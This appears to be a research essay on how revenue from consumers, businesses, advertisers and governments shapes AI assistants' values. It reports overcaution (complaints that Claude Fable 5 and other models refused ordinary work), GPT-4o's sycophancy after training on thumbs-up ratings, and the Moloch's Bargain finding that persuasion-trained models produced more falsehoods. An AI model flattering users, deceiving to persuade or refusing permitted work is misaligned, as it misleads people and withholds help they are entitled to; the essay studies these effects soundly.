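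Users mostly exerted this pressure by complaining. OpenAI reacted within days in both April and August 2025, too soon for many cancelled subscriptions to have affected its revenue. When it explained what had happened, OpenAI mentioned feedback but not cancellations. The August complaints may still have had more influence because they came from people who could stop paying. By January 2026 most of GPT-4o's users had moved to newer models, which left fewer people to defend it. This resembles Hirschman's railway, except that these users switched to another product from the same company.

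The critics in April and the protesters in August may have wanted compatible things. A person can want an assistant that is kind to her and still tells her that her business plan won't work. OpenAI's new settings let users adjust the assistant's warmth, but that doesn't guarantee an honest opinion of the plan.

### Choosing a chatbot on one's own side

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two chatbots to help them check eight political headlines. The researchers listed examples of the news outlets each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't label either as left-wing or right-wing. They told the first chatbot to answer from a left-leaning point of view and the second from a right-leaning one. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot,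 as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

This could be the variety Inserra hopes for, with people choosing an assistant that shares their values, or it could be the taste for confirmation in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers. The choice alone doesn't show which, since a liberal may pick The Guardian over Breitbart because she thinks it is more accurate or because she expects it to agree with her. More than a third of conservatives and most moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, so some people probably chose the sources they considered more reliable.

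People's responses to the answers were more encouraging. Their trust in a headline fell by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale when their chosen chatbot correctly called it false, and rose by 1.09 when the chatbot correctly called it true. In a companion study, 412 people used both chatbots without choosing between them, and their trust moved in the same directions whichever side the chatbot was on. If people only wanted confirmation, we would expect them to have resisted more of these corrections.

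But they also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot they had chosen called a true headline false, their trust in the headline fell by 1.02 points. Mistakes were fairly rare, partly because the researchers told both chatbots to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A company selling a partisan assistant would not have to do this, and its users might believe its mistakes just as readily.

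Participants chose a chatbot before seeing any answers and had to keep it for all eight headlines. Letting them switch halfway would help separate the two explanations. If they mainly left after a correct but unwelcome answer, they would be looking for confirmation, whereas leaving after discovering a mistake would mean that competition was rewarding accuracy.

He and colleagues also cite preliminary research on X, where Republicans tend to ask Grok rather than the more neutral Perplexity to check claims. Some people seem to choose assistants that match their politics outside the laboratory too, at least when they can reach either one with a short message.

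### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to a model's honesty when its maker trains it to win people over. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks, which were to sell a product, campaign for a candidate and write a social media post about a news story. The training worked as follows:

1. The model reads real material, such as a product description, and writes two competing messages.
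2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, explain what they think of the messages and pick one.
3. The researchers train the model to produce messages like the winner. In one version of the method, they also train it to predict what the audience said.

They then tested the models on new material and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for falsehoods with the second version of the training.

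| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with falsehoods before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts were the exception. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

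The paper's summary makes the effect sound more dramatic. It reports that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are the percentage points by which a trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. The increases in deception are relative to a low starting level. For example, the 188.6% is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The 6.3% and 14.0% sales figures also come from different versions of the training. Llama's 6.3-point gain came with 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the 14.0% increase came with a 5.9-point gain.

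Llama won nearly 6 more sales contests in every 100 after training, but only about 3 more of every 1,000 pitches misrepresented the product, so most of the improvement must have come from better or more persuasive writing rather than falsehoods. The training still made the models less honest without anyone intending it, much as OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic by using thumbs-up ratings.

Simulated customers never use what they buy, so the training doesn't penalise false claims, such as calling headphones waterproof when they aren't. Real sellers face returns, bad reviews and lawsuits. GPT-4o-mini's own biases may also affect the choices of all twenty characters it simulates. El and Zou checked one case with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the pitches had become more appealing, but not that people would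 have stayed satisfied after buying.

The models in this experiment were also used to persuade other people on a client's behalf, so the results apply most directly to a business choosing a model to write its advertisements. A consumer choosing an assistant for herself has more reason to care whether its answers are truthful, provided she can find out.

### Refusals

Users can see refusals more easily than flattery, but there is little evidence on how many people stop using an assistant because of them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised to address "unnecessary refusals" and overly cautious or preachy answers, again citing complaints from users.

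Other evidence suggests that users want fewer refusals, including the frustration with censorship in Awan and colleagues' survey and the Gemini app's worse reviews after it began to block harmless requests. But people who leave bad reviews may keep using the app.

A company could use its own records to measure whether refusals make users leave. When it tightens a filter, the assistant starts refusing some requests it would have answered a week earlier. The company could compare how many of the refused users come back over the next month with how many came back after making similar requests before the change. If the two numbers were close, people would be complaining about refusals without leaving over them.

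Consumer pressure, whatever its size, mostly favours fewer refusals, because the strangers a refusal protects can't reward it. Parents are a partial exception, since some would choose a stricter assistant for their children. OpenAI has tried to satisfy both these parents and adults who want fewer refusals by estimating which users are under 18 and planning a more permissive version for adults. Separating users by age may work for erotica or violent fiction, but it can't resolve the conflict between users who want help with fraud and the people they would defraud.

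### In the moment and on reflection

People may reward one kind of assistant while using it but, on reflection, prefer another. Suppose a man writes a furious resignation letter at midnight and gives a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls it powerful. A month later, without a job, he may wish the assistant had told him to wait until morning.

The experiments contain hints of such a gap. Before trying any assistant, 228 people in one of Ibrahim's studies said that they valued emotional support and recognition much more from people close to them than from AI. They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either source. Yet when another 391 people used the assistants, they rated the agreeing one higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but not for practical advice. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness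 more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but participants in Naveed and Fain's own study liked the most accurate assistant least.

It is easy to say in a survey that you value the truth, so the answer may not reflect your considered view. Asking people months later which advice they were glad to have received would give better evidence, but the longest of these experiments lasted three weeks.

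Companies mostly learn how users react in the moment. Before a release, OpenAI examines thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, which all measure how people respond during a conversation or soon afterwards. A cancelled subscription could reflect a more considered judgement, because the customer has had weeks to see how the advice turned out. But the man who resigned will cancel only if he blames the assistant, and he may remember it as having supported him. Cancellations therefore reflect users' considered preferences fairly well when an assistant writes code that crashes, but poorly when it gives advice about a job or a marriage.

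In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being and evaluated by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals. Users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

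Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, since most of their participants chose the agreeing assistant when they could compare all three. But those participants chose immediately after discussing a personal problem. People who choose before they have anything to be defensive about might prefer the challenging assistant, and might accept its criticism when a problem arises. Researchers could test this by asking some people to choose a style before they describe a problem and others afterwards. If many more chose the challenging assistant beforehand, a lasting setting would be a better guide for companies to what users want than their reactions to each answer.

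Companies would also need a reason to offer such a mode. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward longer use, even when a user would be better off with less. A flat monthly subscription creates less of a conflict, because a customer who follows good advice, closes the app and still renews pays the same fee and costs less to serve.

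## Whose money counts: businesses, developers, advertisers and governments

Losing consumers over the values it gives its assistant hurts a company only to the extent that it depends on their money. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for each use, mainly businesses and developers. OpenAI now also earns more from businesses than from consumers. These buyers may want different things from an assistant than consumers do, and a single one can pay as much as millions of individuals.

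### Who pays

Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Usage charges brought in $13.1 billion (80%) and subscriptions the other $3.2 billion, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an analysis of the filing by the Chinese technology publication 极客公园. The subscriptions include company plans as well as Claude Pro and Max, which individuals buy, so individual subscriptions must bring in less than a fifth of revenue, and perhaps much less.

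More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), so those five paid an average of about $180 million a month each. It would take about 9 million people on $20-a-month plans to pay as much as one of them.

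OpenAI's own filing is still confidential, so its figures come from executives and leaks and have been less reliable. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $50 billion instead of the $70 billion reported earlier. Consumers supplied about 60% of revenue at the start of 2026. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue came from businesses by August. She had expected business revenue to match consumer revenue only at the end of the year.

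Businesses probably provide between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in November that they provide more than half, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). 财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reported that total revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter to about $10 billion, an increase of about $3.3 billion, while business revenue doubled. Unless consumer revenue fell, business revenue grew by at most about $3.3 billion, and because it doubled, it reached at most about $6.7 billion, or two-thirds of the total.

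Google doesn't publish Gemini's revenue. It counts AI sales to businesses as part of its cloud division's revenue and groups consumer plans with YouTube subscriptions and phones. Advertising, mostly on search and YouTube, supplied nearly three-quarters of its parent company's revenue in 2025, so Google could lose many Gemini subscribers before its investors noticed.

### Why Anthropic still wants individuals

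Anthropic records the cost of serving free users as a sales and marketing expense. It expects some of them to like Claude, take it to work and persuade their employers to buy it. Software developers have spread Claude this way without the help of a large sales force. Anthropic warns investors that a rival with a stronger consumer app could win these users first and then their employers.

Losing a developer can therefore cost Anthropic much more than her subscription. Suppose she pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, and one in 200 developers like her persuades an employer to spend $100,000 a year. Each developer then brings in an average of $500 a year in business sales, about twice what she pays herself. A retired teacher who uses Claude to plan a garden brings in no such sales, so Anthropic has most reason to worry about losing the consumers who resemble its business customers.

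Anthropic's reporting to investors reflects this. The filing doesn't give the number of daily users, monthly users or subscribers. Anthropic also leaves Pro and Max plans out of its measure of how much existing customers increase their spending because, it says, fixed-price plans can't show such changes.

### What a free user is worth to advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In December, Sarah Friar said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher rate may not last into January.

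That works out to $1.80 to $2.70 a year for each of roughly 1.1 billion free users, compared with about 11 cents early in the trial. Free users now bring in some revenue, but it still takes around 90 to 130 of them to match one person on a $20-a-month plan. If everyone who joined the ChatGPT boycott had been a free user and left for good, OpenAI would have lost at most $7 million a year in advertising revenue.

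Advertising also makes some conversations more valuable than others. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT while choosing software or planning a renovation. Someone deciding which drill to buy is worth more to those advertisers than someone wondering whether she needs one. OpenAI therefore has a reason to prefer an assistant that encourages purchases, even if no advertiser asks for it.

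OpenAI has promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let advertisers see private chats, as 杨 reported in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026). Users can check the labels, but if the answers slightly encouraged shopping, that would be as hard to spot as any other slant. Commercial pressure to relax the separation may grow. Advertising agencies complained of poor results days before the August announcement, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Advertisements that draw more closely on the conversation would probably work better.

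Advertisers have little hold over ChatGPT so far. They supply about 4–6% of OpenAI's revenue, so losing all of them would hurt OpenAI far less than the advertiser walkout hurt X. That could change, because OpenAI reportedly wants staff to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). How much a free user matters to OpenAI would then depend more on how many advertisements that user sees.

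### What businesses look for

A business is responsible for what an assistant tells its customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger learned of the mistake only when the airline refused him a refund. An airline that has had to pay for such an error has a good reason to test its next assistant before buying it.

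Refusals also affect businesses differently from individuals. A person can rephrase a refused request right away, but an insurer that runs 10,000 claims through a model overnight may not discover the refusals until morning. If the model always refuses the same 1%, the insurer can assign staff to those 100 claims. If an update raises the rate to 5% without warning, 500 claims are late. The insurer may therefore prefer a predictable model with a slightly irritating rule to a more permissive one that changes every month.

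Cost has become a common reason for businesses to consider other AI providers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and a technology executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic has responded on price, telling investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, as Rijo reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

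### How quickly their money moves

A business that pays by use can leave gradually by sending some of its work to another model. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These marketplaces also offer other companies' models, so a customer can often switch without negotiating with a new supplier, though it still has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests.

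In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. Ramp counts payments by businesses that use its company cards and expense software, and these businesses may not represent firms in general. The count also gives a start-up with one subscription the same weight as a bank, and a firm that pays both companies counts for both.

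The companies' own revenue figures show growth shifting the other way a few months later. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 150% in the second quarter, an estimate based on its half-year total and third-quarter figure, to 45% in the third. OpenAI's rose from 18% to nearly 50% over the same period. Both companies were still growing, so the shift was mostly in where new spending went, but it was much faster than any in the record of search engines or phones.

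Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to the quality of several models that people disliked, a problem with how its Fable model retains data, and an impressive new model from OpenAI. Some people also blame a seasonal dip. Of these, only data retention is clearly a value choice. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model whose maker stores the data they send, however good the model is.

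Businesses also adopt new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026). Many of these customers will have moved from an older Claude to a newer one, so the figure is weak evidence about their loyalty to Anthropic. It does mean that a change of values in a new model reaches most of the company's paid use within six months, and buyers have a new reason to compare suppliers just as often.

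### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 people complained on social media that Claude Fable 5 was refusing ordinary work and that developers were moving to OpenAI. Developers should find refusals one of the easiest value choices to punish, because they can see in their records which requests failed and send the same requests to another company's model the same day.

The timing makes the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic launched Fable in early June, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to withdraw it, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Customers regained access on 1 July. A developer who moved to OpenAI in mid-June may have left because Fable had refused her requests or because it was unavailable.

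OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32% in July, which fits the idea that developers were moving. It fits other explanations equally well, including that customers didn't want to depend again on a model that could suddenly be withdrawn. The revenue figures also don't separate the effect of refusals from that of data retention, price or the quality of OpenAI's models. Services that route developers' requests among many models could provide firmer evidence. If they recorded a shift away from Fable during the three days before the withdrawal, the order couldn't explain it.

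Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has changed usage limits and its models' capabilities, that it may do so again, and that this can damage its reputation. Some of these changes have led to accusations that it misled customers about what they were getting. The filing describes unpredictability in general and doesn't establish that Fable refused too much.

### The government's terms

Governments can attach conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements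 or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

Guidance from the White House budget office followed in December 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies must ask suppliers for their acceptable use rules, information about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no score that a model must reach, so agencies have a lot of room to decide what "neutral" means.

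The order applies only to what agencies buy, but it could affect everyone if companies find it easier to change one model than to maintain two. In October and November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their models. The order may have encouraged them, though both had talked about neutrality before it. Both companies' models still answered liberals and conservatives differently in Timoneda's audit. It is unclear whether the order's exception for judgements that a user prompts would cover this.

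The government's purchases brought in very little money at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their assistants for $1. They presumably wanted civil servants to get used to the products and to be on good terms with the administration. The government gets no leverage from paying $1, but it has leverage because it controls export licences and can influence what its contractors buy.

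### Anthropic's sales after the designation

When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, he said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon. If they had stopped dealing with Anthropic, it would have lost much of its computing power and access to the marketplaces that brought in $7.8 billion in the first half of the year, compared with at most $200 million from the cancelled Pentagon contract.

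The announcement cited no legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026), so contractors had to guess what it covered. After the formal notice arrived in March, Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (*The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, 2026). On that reading, a contractor could keep using Claude for its payroll software or its civilian customers.

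Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that Anthropic still risked losing a wide range of government business. Yet its total sales grew enormously.

| Anthropic's revenue, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| First quarter | about $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter | about $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion |

At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic earned the value of the Pentagon contract in less than two days. Sales might have grown faster without the designation, and some contractors probably avoided Claude to be safe. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could lose revenue and customers because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But most businesses evidently stayed despite the Pentagon's disapproval.

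They probably didn't come because they admired Anthropic's position on weapons either. Businesses were already buying Claude to write software, and their spending was rising each month before the dispute began. Companies that can defy the government on values and still grow have some independence. That independence also depends on courts and contractors reading such orders narrowly. If Hegseth's first version had held, one customer, the government, could have decided which assistants everybody else could buy based on its opinion of autonomous weapons.

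The June order to withdraw Fable was harder to offset by selling to others, because it used export controls and so affected every customer. Such an order could also influence the market without any government spending. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model and foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

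Anthropic is also unusually able to bear such losses. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion in hand, and its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters under the share structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This protects the founders from pressure by customers and investors, whether they want fewer rules or better ones.

### Whether businesses protect consumers

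Businesses could be the careful buyers who, in Schwartz and Wilde's argument, protect everyone else. A business can test a model on thousands of cases and write promises into a contract.

An invented example shows when this works. Two companies each take in $100 million a month. Making its assistant more flattering would raise each company's revenue from consumers by 5% but cut its revenue from businesses, which want accuracy, by 2%.

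| Share of revenue from businesses | Gain from consumers | Loss from businesses | Result with one model for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | The model stays candid |
| 55% | $2.25 million | $1.1 million | The model becomes more flattering |

Businesses protect consumers at the first company, where they supply most of the money, but not at the second. Even the first company will flatter consumers if a separate version for them costs less than $1 million a month, because businesses will keep the candid model and have no reason to complain.

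AI companies already treat businesses and consumers differently. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on its business customers' data. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it train on their chats. Businesses have won a default protection that many consumers say they want but haven't received.

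Developers also get more stability, because they can usually choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until its maker retires it, normally after months of notice. For example, they could still use GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025.

Governments can also get models that refuse different requests. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. A company that can tailor models this way doesn't have to loosen its rules for everyone to please one buyer, which should reassure people who fear that military customers will shape the assistant they use at home. It also means that a strict buyer won't necessarily make that assistant safer.

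### What operators want

Many people use these models through an operator, which may want things its customers don't. An airline wants its assistant to quote fares accurately, because the airline may have to pay for errors, but it would rather the assistant didn't volunteer that a passenger could claim compensation for a late flight. The assistant can satisfy the airline by answering every question correctly and never bringing up compensation itself.

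OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators restrict what a model discusses, within limits. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to narrow Claude's help but not to turn Claude against the basic interests of the people using it. Claude should still tell them what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. A person using an operator's product therefore relies on Anthropic to refuse something a paying customer might want. She can't take her business away from Anthropic because she isn't its customer.

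Enforcing rules on paying customers can be expensive. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on first-half revenue alone, several times the value of the lost Pentagon contract. The violations could range from fraud to use in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so not all of them concern values. Still, a company that enforces its policies has to turn away far more money than any consumer boycott has threatened.

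### What companies can't easily separate

Retention periods, filters and standing instructions are easy to vary between groups of customers. It is harder to change habits that come from a model's main training for one group alone, such as whether it admits uncertainty or gives in when someone argues back. Demand from businesses is therefore most likely to protect consumers when it shapes these habits. For example, a programmer needs a model that tells her when her code is wrong, and that training may carry over to a conversation about her marriage.

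Researchers could test whether it does carry over by putting the same business plans and family quarrels to ChatGPT and to the same underlying model through OpenAI's developer interface, then repeating this with Claude and Gemini. If the consumer apps were consistently more flattering, the companies would be giving businesses more candid answers than they give consumers.
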